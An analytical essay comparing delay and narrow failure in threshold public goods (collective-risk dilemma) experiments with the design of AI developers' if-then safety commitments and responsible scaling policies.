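# Delay in threshold public goods games and the design of if-then AI safety commitments

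## The threshold game and the if-then commitment

In a threshold public goods game, players secure a shared benefit only if their contributions together reach a fixed target. Researchers use it to study problems in which falling short counts as failure, however much people have already paid. Climate change is the usual example. *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a study of how rich and poor players share the burden, likens the target to the goal of keeping global warming within 1.5 °C of pre-industrial levels. In one version of the game, the collective-risk dilemma, the group plays over several rounds, and if it misses the target, its members will probably lose all the money they have kept. Some groups in these experiments put off paying until late, and many of the groups that fail miss the target by a small sum.

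An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer that if a model has dangerous capability X, the developer will hold it back unless safeguards Y are in place. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies along these lines.

Threshold games and if-then commitments come from separate literatures, but both require somebody to contribute money or work before a certain point, and both let people put this off for a while without visible harm. The experiments therefore give some reason to worry that if-then commitments leave safety work until late, although a laboratory game with €40 per person is very different from the development of AI.

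### The rules and the payoffs

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard collective-risk dilemma in a 2008 experiment. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the experiment, restates the rules. Six players receive €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They choose at the same time, and see what each of the others paid before the next round begins. If the group reaches the target of €120, the players keep whatever they have not paid in, and the experimenters spend the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group misses it, the players lose the money they kept with a probability of 90 per cent. Contributions are not refunded in either case.

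Write *c* for what one player pays over the ten rounds and *C* for what the whole group pays. The player's average payoff in euros is then

- 40 − *c*, if *C* is 120 or more;
- 0.1 × (40 − *c*), if *C* is less than 120.

Each player's fair share, an equal split of the target, is €20. The table shows what happens when everyone pays that, and when they pay more or less.

| What the players pay | Group total | Average payoff per player |
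|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays nothing | €0 | €4.00 |
| Everyone pays €10 | €60 | €3.00 |
| Five pay €20, one pays €18 | €118 | €2.00 (€2.20 for the one who paid €18) |
| Everyone pays €20 | €120 | €20.00 |
| Everyone pays €22 | €132 | €18.00 |

If a group misses the target, its players have only a one in ten chance of keeping their remaining money, so paying more without reaching the target lowers their average payoff. That payoff falls from €4 when the group pays nothing to about €2 when it pays €118. Another €2 reaches the target and multiplies the average payoff by ten. In a narrow failure, a group pays most of the target but misses by a small amount. It has spent about half its money and will probably lose the rest, so its members would have done better, on average, by paying nothing. Narrow failures were common in the 2008 experiment.

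These figures depend on the 90 per cent risk. Milinski and colleagues also ran the game with risks of 50 and 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, players who pay nothing keep €36 on average, while those who pay the fair share keep €20. At 50 per cent, both choices leave €20 on average. A player gains from a group effort in which everyone pays equally only when the risk is above 50 per cent.

### Free-riding and the two kinds of equilibrium

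Free-riding means keeping one's own money while others pay for a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose five players pay €24 each and the sixth pays nothing. The group reaches the €120 threshold, so the five keep €16 each and the sixth keeps €40. Any of the five would rather be in the sixth player's position, but if one of them also stops paying, the total drops to €96 and all six will probably lose everything.

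That last step distinguishes the game from the ordinary public goods game, in which each player's benefit rises in proportion to the total, as *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* explains. In the ordinary game, a player who holds back €2 costs the group a little and usually gains by it. With a target, the same €2 may make no difference, or it may decide whether six people keep their savings.

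Game theorists call the stable outcomes of such a game Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, identify two kinds in this game.

In the first, nobody pays, and each player can expect €4. A single player could put in at most €40, which would leave the group €80 short, so paying would only reduce the savings that the player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping. All six would be far better off if each paid a fair share, but no one can bring that about alone.

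In the second, the group pays exactly €120, and a player who has paid €20 and keeps €20 could not have done better by paying €2 more or less. Paying €2 less would have brought the total to €118 and the player's expected payoff to €2.20. Paying €2 more would have left the player with €18 and gained the group nothing. The split need not be fair. In the example with one free-rider, each of the five payers keeps €16, while a payer who gave nothing would expect only €4. But a player who has to pay more than €36 keeps less than €4, and would do better to pay nothing and take the risk.

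Totals between zero and €120 are not equilibria. If the total is €60, everyone who has paid would have done better to pay nothing, and if it is €118, nearly everyone would have done better to pay €2 more. So players who knew one another's plans would not choose to fall just short of €120, but it happens because they have to guess what the others will pay.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen also point out that a player's payoff does not depend on when the player pays. They count 19 different sequences of payments that add up to a fair share in a game of four rounds, and 8,953 in a game of ten. If the group succeeds, each of those 8,953 sequences leaves the player with €20.

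A late start uses up the group's room for error. Six players can contribute at most €24 per round, or €240 over the whole game, which is twice the €120 they need. The group's slack is the most it can still contribute minus the amount it still needs to reach the target. At the start, the slack is €120. A group that contributes nothing for five rounds has no slack left, so it can reach the target only if every player contributes €4 in every remaining round.

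### What an if-then commitment contains

The standard account of if-then commitments is Holden Karnofsky's paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, published in September 2024. Such a commitment has four parts.

The developer first names a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which ordinary precautions no longer suffice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats such thresholds as conditions for going ahead, so a developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold or if adequate safeguards are in place. Tests then show where a model stands relative to the threshold, and a result that puts the promised safeguards into force is called the trigger. The safeguards include security against theft, limits on who may use the model and for what, and monitoring of its use. Finally, the developer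 promises to stop or postpone developing or deploying the model if the safeguards are not ready.

In Karnofsky's extended example, the danger is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, putting such weapons within reach of many more people. He sets the threshold at a model that could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, he suggests this might mean giving someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a chance of success above 10 per cent.

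If a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice out of it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once a model shows signs of approaching the threshold.

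Testing for this capability is harder than the commitment suggests. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they succeeded in making and releasing a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Karnofsky writes that most developers instead run tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions on chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert, though it may improve with different prompts, further training or better tools. A good result is much less informative, because a model that can answer questions may not be able to guide somebody through laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so the safeguards come into force when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

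He also accepts that an early, voluntary commitment may include an escape clause. A developer could reserve the right to stop complying if a rival that had made no such commitment were close to building more capable models. What one company does would then depend on what it expects the others to do, much as a player's choice does in the game.

### Why its advocates want to wait for evidence

The main argument for if-then commitments is that they avoid unnecessary safeguards. Strong safeguards are expensive and delay product releases, and protecting a model against theft by terrorists achieves little if the model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Karnofsky presents the commitment as a way to contain the danger without burdening models that do not pose it.

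This also makes the idea a political compromise. People who think the capability is imminent can expect the promise to produce safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect it to require little more than the tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the same case a year earlier to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued that under RSPs, if the tests were accurate enough, development would halt where such capabilities appeared and otherwise continue.

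In the same year, 25 researchers doubted that condition, although they favoured the general approach. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that requirements tighten if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. They asked major companies to publish if-then commitments to cover the time until regulation is complete. However, they warned that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so decisions based on them need large safety margins. In their view, being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. If they are right, waiting saves less than it appears to, at least for safeguards that take a long time to build.

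### Where the commitments came from

The idea took shape in 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, consulted with several parties about what it called responsible scaling policies. Karnofsky helped METR define them and make the public case for them. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such company policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. In the extreme case, they undertook to "not develop or deploy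 a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the limits they had set. Karnofsky's paper appeared four months later and described these policies as examples of a single framework. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated such documents in 2025, most of them still voluntary. Some of the early promises have since changed a good deal. Anthropic, for example, substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

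Anthropic's first version turned the general form into a policy by defining a scale of AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. Level 3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that would probably stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. It also promised strong measures against misuse and intensive testing by experts before deployment. It would pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

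### When the work begins

On paper, the safeguards in these policies are due before the danger arrives, and an if-then commitment allows developers to start on them early. METR described the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky expected companies to plan backwards from the threshold, since a developer that foresees the capability in a given number of years can hire and fund its security teams accordingly. Anthropic reported in its first policy that it was already preparing the level 3 measures, which it expected to take substantial effort and investment.

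It does little to make them start early, though. A developer does not have to act until the trigger occurs, and before then the work competes for money and staff with projects that bring in revenue. The early policies even postponed some of the planning. Anthropic defined safeguards for the next level only, and promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework because its promise to halt development applies only once a model has passed the critical capability threshold. A model could then have the dangerous capability while its developer still lacked adequate safeguards.

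How much this matters depends on the lead time and the warning time. The lead time is how long a developer needs to build the safeguards and check that they work. The warning time runs from the trigger to the moment the capability becomes dangerous. A developer that waits for the trigger before starting work will be ready only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. Otherwise, safety depends on the developer keeping its promise to hold the model back when doing so means giving up the most. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players know the target, the deadline and the size of the loss from the first round, and some groups still put off contributing until late in the game. Does a promise that starts the work only when somebody observes the danger lead to the same delay?

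## How late groups pay and how narrowly they fail

The comparison with if-then commitments depends on how much players put off paying. Two claims about these experiments need separate evidence: that groups pay late, and that groups which fail come close to the target. A group could pay steadily for ten rounds and still end €4 short, or pay nothing for five rounds and then reach the target exactly.

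An even pace is the baseline for timing. In the standard game, six players keeping to it together pay €12 a round and have paid €60 by the end of round five. A group that delays pays more than half of its final total after that point. Narrowness is measured by the shortfall, which is the target minus what the group paid. The cutoff for a narrow failure is a matter of judgement, but €12 is useful because a group that misses by less than that would have succeeded with one more round at the even pace.

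### The 2008 experiment

Milinski and colleagues ran the game with 30 groups, ten at each level of risk. Five groups reached the €120 target at 90 per cent risk, one did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

The five groups that failed at 90 per cent risk paid €112.80 on average, which was €7.20, or 6 per cent, short of the target. Two players could have closed that gap by each paying €4 instead of nothing in a single round. Cloos and Greiff (2021), in *Combating Climate Change*, put the average for all ten groups at €118.20, so the five successful groups must have paid about €123.60. The average success and the average failure therefore differed by less than €11, which is less than a group on the even pace pays in one round.

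This is the clearest evidence for narrow failure, and it comes from five groups. Groups facing lower risks missed by more. Cloos and Greiff report an average total of €92.20 at 50 per cent risk and €73 at 10 per cent. Without the one group that succeeded, the groups at 50 per cent averaged €89 at most, more than €30 short of the threshold. The groups at 10 per cent fell €47 short on average, but a player at that risk does best by paying nothing, so it is perhaps surprising that they paid as much as they did.

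The 2008 experiment offers less support for delay. Almost everyone paid the fair share of €2 in the first round. Payments then fell, most at the two lower risks, and in the second half of the game more players paid €4. Milinski and colleagues described the path as "slightly U-shaped". At 90 per cent risk, groups averaged €11.82 a round over the whole game, against the €12 they needed, so by the end they had made up nearly all of whatever they held back in the middle rounds.

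### Timing in later experiments

The closest repetition is the control treatment in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020). Twelve groups played by the 2008 rules at 90 per cent risk, for experimental money and without any mention of climate change. Eight reached the target. The average group paid close to 12 units a round, but its payments fell slightly after round five and recovered only in round ten. Groups did delay somewhat, since the last round had to make up for the four before it, but the amounts are small.

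Individual players were less regular than their groups. Only 11 of the 72 players paid 2 units in every round, and ten of those 11 were in groups that succeeded. In the successful groups, slightly more players paid above half a fair share in the second half of the game than in the first. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest these players may have been making up for procrastination. Players in successful groups also tended to pay a little more after the others had paid less, but the relation was not statistically significant.

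A larger sample shows no late rise. In Wicker (2025), *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, 30 groups of five played over nine rounds with a target of 90 units and a 70 per cent risk. In this treatment, called Linear, a payment counted the same whenever a player made it. Groups paid 27.7 units in the first three rounds, 27.3 in the middle three (by subtraction) and 25.8 in the last three. Reaching the target at an even pace would have taken 30 units every three rounds. The paper is an unfinished working draft, so these figures may change.

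The average group in Wicker's experiment was slightly behind an even pace from the start and never caught up. After six rounds it still needed 35 units and could contribute up to 60, which left a slack of 25, compared with 30 for a group on the even pace. A regression is consistent with this. After controlling for the group's earlier payments and other factors, it found that the probability that a player paid nothing rose by almost seven percentage points with each round. But the regression also includes groups whose early payments counted extra, so it is weak evidence about this treatment alone.

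In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) give more detail than such averages provide. They ran 40 groups of six at 50 per cent risk. A computer fixed the contributions for the first three rounds so that every group had €36 in the common account, exactly what an even pace required. Players chose their own contributions in the remaining seven rounds. In half of the groups, every player had paid the same amount by round four. In the other half, the computer had taken €12 from each of three players and nothing from the rest, leaving the "poor" players with €28 each and the "rich" ones with €40. In half of the groups of each type, players could also make non-binding pledges after rounds three and seven about how much they would pay.

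The unequal groups with pledges paid €72 on average over the seven free rounds, €31.80 of it in the last three. That is 44 per cent of the money in 43 per cent of the rounds, so these groups hardly paid late. Among equal groups with pledges, payments of €4 were 71 per cent more frequent in rounds eight to ten than in rounds five to seven, while payments of €2 became rarer. In the unequal groups without pledges, payments of €4 became 21 per cent less frequent between the same rounds, and players paid nothing 32 per cent more often.

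Seven of the ten equal groups with pledges succeeded, compared with only two of the ten unequal groups without pledges. In these two treatments, more frequent high payments at the end thus went with a higher success rate. If that holds more widely, a flat average may include both groups that are catching up and groups that are giving up. Wicker's figures are consistent with this. The spread between his groups' payments was nearly three times as wide in the last three rounds as in the first three. Some of the low-paying groups had presumably given up on the target, while others had already reached it.

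Few groups delay their first payments. In Wicker's experiment, players paid an average of 1.85 units in the first round, against a fair share of 2, and 9 per cent paid nothing. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* used groups of four that needed £0.75 a round from each player, and players in its three treatments started with £0.78, £0.88 and £0.98. Cloos and Greiff had a computer bring each group halfway to its target before the players took over. Each player then needed to pay 4 units a round, and players averaged between 3.78 and 4.97 in their first round, depending on the treatment. The slowest start was in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, where groups paid a little over €9 in their first free round instead of €12.

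The general claim that groups pay late is weak. Most groups start near the even pace, many then drift somewhat below it, and some of those later pay more to catch up. None of these averages shows players holding back for the whole first half, which some simulations of the game predict. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that people who know the target and the deadline leave nearly all of the work until the end, and an argument about AI developers that relies on this idea needs other evidence.

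The game limits how much delay it can show, though, because the cap on each payment rules out a start later than round six. If players could pay everything in the last round, they might well wait longer. Averages over ten or 30 groups also don't rule out that a few groups waited a long time and then rushed.

### Small differences at the start

Groups that pay more early are more likely to succeed. In the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, successful groups paid an average of €11.40 in the first free round, while failing groups paid €7.30. In unequal groups, much of the difference came from the rich players, who paid €9.83 each over the first three free rounds in groups that succeeded and €6.67 in groups that failed.

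The gap of about €4 after one round is a trivial amount of money. A single extra payment of €4 in any of the next six rounds would have closed or nearly closed it. Tavoni and colleagues therefore think the first payments matter as a signal to other players that one intends to make the effort. Cloos and Greiff also found that a group's payments in its first three free rounds predicted its success well, even after they controlled for the size of the possible loss and for inequality between the players.

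These comparisons do not show that early payment causes success, because none of them assigned groups at random to start early or late. A group of cautious or generous people will probably pay more at both the start and the end, and would have succeeded anyway. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, the treatment with the highest opening payments also had the highest success rate, 90 per cent against 75 per cent in the other two, but with only 20 groups in each treatment, that difference could easily be chance.

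### Success rates and shortfalls

Success rates vary widely between experiments. For players with equal money and a known target, *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019) lists rates from 50 per cent (Tavoni and colleagues) through 60 per cent (Brown and Kroll) to 87 per cent (Burton-Chellew and colleagues). It also matters when people receive the benefit. Cloos and Greiff recount an experiment in which Jacquet and colleagues put a separate sum at risk and paid it out to successful groups after one day, after seven days, or as newly planted oak trees. Seven of ten groups succeeded when the money came the next day, four of eleven when it came a week later, and none of eleven when they played for oak trees.

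The table compares the main experiments. The shortfall is a percentage of the full target. Where the published figures give only an average for all groups, it is the smallest shortfall consistent with that average. The last column shows the share that groups paid in the second half of the game or, for some entries, in the last few rounds only. A dash means there is no figure.

| Experiment | Groups | Risk of loss | Groups that succeeded | Average shortfall of failing groups | Share paid late |
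|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues | 10 | 90% | 5 | 6% | — |
| Milinski and colleagues | 10 | 50% | 1 | 26% or more | — |
| Milinski and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 0 | 39% | — |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, known deadline | 12 | 90% | 8 | — | close to half |
| Wicker, Linear | 30 | 70% | 16 | 22% or more | 32% in the last third |
| Tavoni and colleagues, equal players | 10 | 50% | 5 | 42% | — |
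| The same, with pledges | 10 | 50% | 7 | 48% | — |
| Tavoni and colleagues, unequal players | 10 | 50% | 2 | 20% | — |
| The same, with pledges | 10 | 50% | 6 | 27% | 44% in the last three of seven free rounds |
| *When Fairness Is Not Enough* | 60 | 50% | 48 | 19% | — |
| Cloos and Greiff | 60 | certain loss of 55–95% of a separate sum | 46 | — | — |

Only the 2008 groups at 90 per cent risk failed narrowly on average. Everywhere else with a figure, the failing groups missed by about a fifth of the target or more. The percentages even flatter the groups of Tavoni and colleagues, because the computer had paid the first €36. Failing groups of equal players without pledges ended with €70, so of the €84 they had to raise themselves they raised €34. (The article's main text puts the gap between equal and unequal failing groups at €15, where the averages in its supplement give €25.50, so these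 figures may not be exact.)

In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, the shortfall may have little to do with timing. Each group had two rich players with £20 each and two poor players with £10 each, and had to collect £30. Before the game, players said on average that a fair total contribution would be £7.50 for a rich player and £4.04 for a poor one, or about £23 for the group. Failing groups went on to pay about £24. They may have fallen short because the amounts their members thought fair did not add up to the target, which could also happen in a one-round game.

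### Groups that gave up and groups that kept trying

An average shortfall can be misleading when some groups stopped trying. At 50 per cent risk, giving up costs little. In Tavoni and colleagues' equal groups, a player could expect €17 if nobody paid after round three, compared with €20 if everyone paid a fair share. Six of the eight equal groups that failed ended with €70 or less, and they often behaved as if they had silently agreed to gamble. At 90 per cent risk, giving up costs far more, so a group that has fallen behind has much more reason to keep paying.

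The unequal groups were less inclined to gamble. Only two of the 12 that failed ended at €70 or below, and many were still trying to reach €120 in the last rounds. Excluding the groups that Tavoni and colleagues classed as having given up, poor players in the failed groups paid €21 on average and rich players €16. With three of each, that makes a total of €111, €9 short of the target. The percentages they report fit six such groups, which would mean that the other six averaged about €75 and that the overall average of €93 is not typical of either set.

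This second result at 50 per cent risk is close to the 2008 figure for 90 per cent. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because groups were probably classed as having tried partly on the basis of their totals, and leaving out low totals raises the average. But it suggests that narrow failure is typical of groups that keep paying until the end, at either level of risk.

In three of Cloos and Greiff's six treatments, players could take up to 3 units a round out of the common account as well as pay in up to 8. Nine groups in these treatments failed to reach the target of 480 units. Six of them could no longer reach it when the last round began. The other three still could, but ended at 476, 467 and 449, about 1 to 6 per cent short.

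The group that ended at 476 units had 475 with one round to go. It needed 5 more, and its six players could have paid in up to 48. Four of them paid 1, 2, 2 and 2 units, which would have been enough, but the other two took out 3 each. The group that ended at 449 had 432 before the last round, so all six players would have had to pay the maximum of 8. Together they paid 17. The group that ended at 467 needed 42 of a possible 48 in the last round and paid 29. These two groups had little or no room for error left by then, as one would expect if late payment leads to narrow failure, while the group that ended at 476 had plenty.

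The same experiment shows why final totals can make a narrow failure look like a wide one. Once the target was out of reach, nearly everyone took out as much as possible. In one treatment, 22 of the 24 players in such groups did so in the last round. Players in the standard game cannot take money out, but it makes sense for them to stop paying once they can no longer reach the target. A group that was only slightly behind in round eight may therefore finish far short of it.

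The evidence for narrow failure is thus stronger than the evidence for delay, but only for groups that keep trying. Among all failing groups, a shortfall of a fifth or more is at least as common as a narrow one. The counts are also small: five groups in the 2008 experiment, probably six in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, and three in Cloos and Greiff's.

Even a few narrow failures matter because they cost players so much. In Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups, the average player could expect €13.75 if the group gave up after contributing €75, but only €10.75 if it kept trying and fell short at €111.

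## Why waiting pays and why the last round often fails

Payments count the same in every round of the standard game, so waiting carries no penalty. A player who holds back €4 can still pay it in the next round, after seeing what the others did, but a player who has already paid can't take the money back. If the others pay more than expected, the player who waited may never need to pay the €4, and if they pay so little that the group can no longer reach the threshold, that player hasn't wasted it. In *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) suggest both free-riding and fear of waste as reasons for late payment in the 2008 experiment.

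At 90 per cent risk, free-riding is a much stronger motive for waiting than fear of waste. Paying €4 that the group turns out not to need leaves a player €4 poorer, but paying €4 into a group that fails leaves them only €0.40 poorer on average, because they would probably have lost the money anyway. At 50 per cent risk, the second loss rises to €2, so fear of waste should matter more when the risk is moderate.

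A player who contributes nothing at first may discourage others who would have contributed. Waiting is also riskier when nobody knows which round will be the last, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that an uncertain end date prompted early contributions.

### How slack runs out

The effect of waiting on the group is easiest to see in its slack, the amount it can still pay minus the amount it still needs. After round *t*, with *C* euros in the common account,

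slack = 24 × (10 − *t*) − (120 − *C*).

In each round, slack falls by €24 minus whatever the group pays. It stays the same if all six players pay €4, falls by €12 if the group pays at the even pace, and falls by €24 if nobody pays. Slack never rises, so once it is below zero, the group can no longer reach the target.

The table shows where a group stands after five rounds, with 30 individual payments still to come. The last column assumes that each of these payments is either missed or the maximum of €4.

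| Group's payment per round so far | Collected | Still needed | Slack | Average payment needed per player per round | Payments the group can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12 | €60 | €60 | €60 | €2.00 | 15 |
| €6 | €30 | €90 | €30 | €3.00 | 7 |
| €2 | €10 | €110 | €10 | €3.67 | 2 |
| €0 | €0 | €120 | €0 | €4.00 | 0 |

Suppose all six players mean to pay €4 in every remaining round, but each slips one time in a hundred, through inattention or a change of mind. A group with no slack needs all 30 payments, so its chance of success is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent. If players slip one time in twenty, the chance is 21 per cent. A group that paid a total of €6 a round in the first half can miss seven payments and still reach the target, so it would almost always succeed in either case.

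Slack also lets players free-ride. A player can hold back money without causing the group to miss the threshold only if the others can make up the shortfall, and when slack is zero they cannot. A group that lets its slack run out therefore loses its protection against mistakes, but its members can no longer free-ride. Much of the theory of delay in this game comes from this trade-off.

### What simulated players learn

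Abou Chakra and Traulsen used computer simulations to see which strategies would spread if players took part in many games and the successful strategies were copied most. For every round, a player's strategy sets a cut-off for the common account, a payment to make if the account has reached the cut-off, and a payment to make if it has not. One player might pay €4 in round six if the account holds less than €60 and nothing otherwise, which makes up for what others have not paid. Another might do the reverse and pay only when the others have already paid a lot. The strategies respond to the total in the account but not to who paid what.

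The first generation plays at random. The program draws groups of six from the population, has them play many games and works out each player's average payoff. Players with higher payoffs leave more copies of their strategy in the next generation. Copying occasionally shifts a cut-off a little or replaces a payment with a random one. The simulated players do not reason about the game.

At 10 per cent risk, payments soon drop to nothing. At 90 per cent, players come to pay half their money on average, and groups reach the target in more than 80 per cent of games. Players pay most of the money in the second half of the game. The dominant pattern at high risk, which Abou Chakra and Traulsen call "fair rational", is to pay nothing in the first five rounds and €4 in each of the last five.

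They also started populations in which everyone played the same way, and measured how long at least half of the population still played that way. The five patterns tested were paying nothing, paying everything, and paying a fair share early, late or evenly. The late pattern lasted longer as the risk rose, and at the highest risks it outlasted all the others.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen's explanation depends on late payers having no room to vary their payments. Of the 8,953 ways to pay a fair share over ten rounds, only one remains for a player who has paid nothing in the first five. If everyone plays this way, no player gains by paying more or less. Early payers are easier to exploit, because if some of them respond to a low account by paying more, a player who holds back gets the benefit without the cost and so leaves more copies.

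How late players can start depends on the cap on each payment. With a cap of *m* euros a round, players need 20/*m* rounds to pay a fair share of €20, so they must start by round 11 − 20/*m*. Abou Chakra and Traulsen tried caps equivalent to €2 up to €20, and payments always began as late as possible. With a cap of €2, players paid in every round, and with a cap of €10, they started in round nine. They add that players need to know the cap, because those who overestimate it may think they can still catch up when they can't.

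These groups usually succeed, even though they leave themselves no room for error, because selection has made the simulated players similar and fairly reliable. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen raised the rate of copying errors, groups reached the target less often. Groups can pay late and still succeed, but only if everyone does exactly what the others need, and six students who play the game once have had no chance to learn this.

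### Why early rounds still matter

Hilbe and colleagues varied the number of rounds to test whether the first half of the game serves any purpose if players learn to pay late. Their simplest game has two players with equal money and a target equal to what one of them owns, so a fair share is half of a player's money.

With a single round, neither player can respond to the other. Above 50 per cent risk, a population can settle on paying fair shares or on paying nothing, depending on its starting mix of players. If one leaves out players who give everything away, the payoffs imply that fair sharing spreads only if the share of players who start by paying nothing is below a third at 60 per cent risk, or below eight in nine at 90 per cent risk.

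With two rounds, players can respond to each other's first move. A strategy now consists of three choices: whether to contribute in round one, whether to contribute in round two if the other player contributed in round one, and whether to contribute in round two if the other player did not. This gives eight strategies. For example, a conditional cooperator contributes in round two only if the other player contributed in round one. A wait-and-see player holds back in round one and contributes in round two only if the other player also held back.

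Hilbe and colleagues simulated 20,000 random starting populations for each version of the game. The second round led more of them to cooperate, and it raised payoffs most at intermediate risks. At those risks, most players paid early, because their payments led conditional cooperators to pay too. But when the loss was nearly certain, payments were twice as likely in round two as in round one.

The larger games gave similar results. Groups of 12 typically failed at a level of risk where pairs almost always succeeded. Extra rounds reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it, and some groups still failed even with 12 rounds and a near-certain loss if they missed the target. Players paid close to the maximum in the last round, although they always made some early payments.

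Hilbe and colleagues conclude that playing several rounds helps groups coordinate and also leads them to delay. Early payments help a population escape the state where nobody pays. Once cooperation is common, players learn to pay later, because late payers are harder to exploit. Paying late also works as a commitment. A player who has paid nothing by round five cannot pay more than a fair share after that, so the others know that this player will not cover what they fail to pay.

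The simulations are a poor guide to how late real players pay. Hilbe and colleagues found that simulated players delayed more than the real players in the 2008 experiment. They also describe the delay in the experiment as significant, which is stronger than the nearly even average payments suggest. They offer several possible reasons why real players delayed less than simulated ones. Real players could see what each individual paid, they played only once and so could not learn, and they may have felt that they ought to pay a fair amount in each round. Hilbe and colleagues predict that experienced players would delay more.

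### The last round

Suppose each player has paid €16 by the start of round ten. The account holds €96, so the group can raise the missing €24 only if all six players now pay €4. Each has €24 left, and the risk is 90 per cent. Let *q* be the chance that all five others pay.

- A player who pays keeps €20 if the others do too, and otherwise has a one in ten chance of keeping it. The average payoff is 20*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 18*q* euros.
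- A player who pays nothing has a one in ten chance of keeping €24, whatever the others do. The average payoff is €2.40.

Paying is better if *q* is above about 2.2 per cent. If the others decide independently, *q* is high enough when each of them pays with a probability of 47 per cent. The €16 each player has already paid makes no difference, since it is gone either way.

By the same calculation, at risk *r*, paying is better if *q* is above (1 − *r*)/(5*r*). At 50 per cent risk, *q* must be above 20 per cent, so a player needs considerably more confidence in the others. At 10 per cent risk, *q* would have to be above 100 per cent, so paying is never worthwhile.

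At 90 per cent risk, then, self-interest alone does not explain well why a group would fail at this point. Nobody can free-ride, because the other players cannot make up for a missing €4. A selfish player might still refuse to pay if they were almost certain that somebody else would refuse, and if everyone believed this, everyone would refuse and the belief would prove correct. But it would be an odd belief to hold when the other players have just paid €16 each.

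Resentment is a more plausible explanation when players have paid different amounts. Suppose the same €96 came from four players who paid €24 each, while two paid nothing. If all six now pay €4, the four keep €12 each and the two free-riders keep €36 each. If one of the four refuses while the others pay, that player loses €10.40 on average and each free-rider loses €32.40. Some people might accept the smaller loss to stop the free-riders from profiting.

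There is little direct evidence that this happens, and Hilbe and colleagues note that researchers still know little about players' reasons. The low success rate of Tavoni and colleagues' unequal groups is consistent with resentment. But in that experiment, a computer decided who paid in the first three rounds, so the rich players had not chosen to free-ride then.

When the gap is smaller, selfish players can easily fail. If a group is €8 short in the last round, its six players can pay exactly €8 in 90 different ways. Each player prefers the ways in which the others pay, and without communication they have no way to settle on one.

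A gap of €4 is a simpler case. Suppose each player has about €20 left and pays either €4 or nothing. A player who pays keeps €16 for certain. A player who does not pay keeps €20 if somebody else pays, and €2 on average if nobody does. Holding back is therefore better as long as the chance that nobody else pays is below 22 per cent. If all six players reason this way, in equilibrium each pays with a probability of about 26 per cent. About 16 per cent of the time, nobody pays and the group misses the target by €4, although any one member could have closed the gap and been far better off.

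Game theorists call this situation a volunteer's dilemma. One person's effort is enough, and everyone would prefer that somebody else make it. Hilbe and colleagues distinguish it from the collective-risk dilemma, where the whole group can share the cost equally and each player must decide when and how much to pay. But a small gap in the last round turns a collective-risk dilemma into a volunteer's dilemma. This may have happened to Cloos and Greiff's group that ended 4 units short. Two members took money out in the last round, perhaps because they expected the others to cover the gap.

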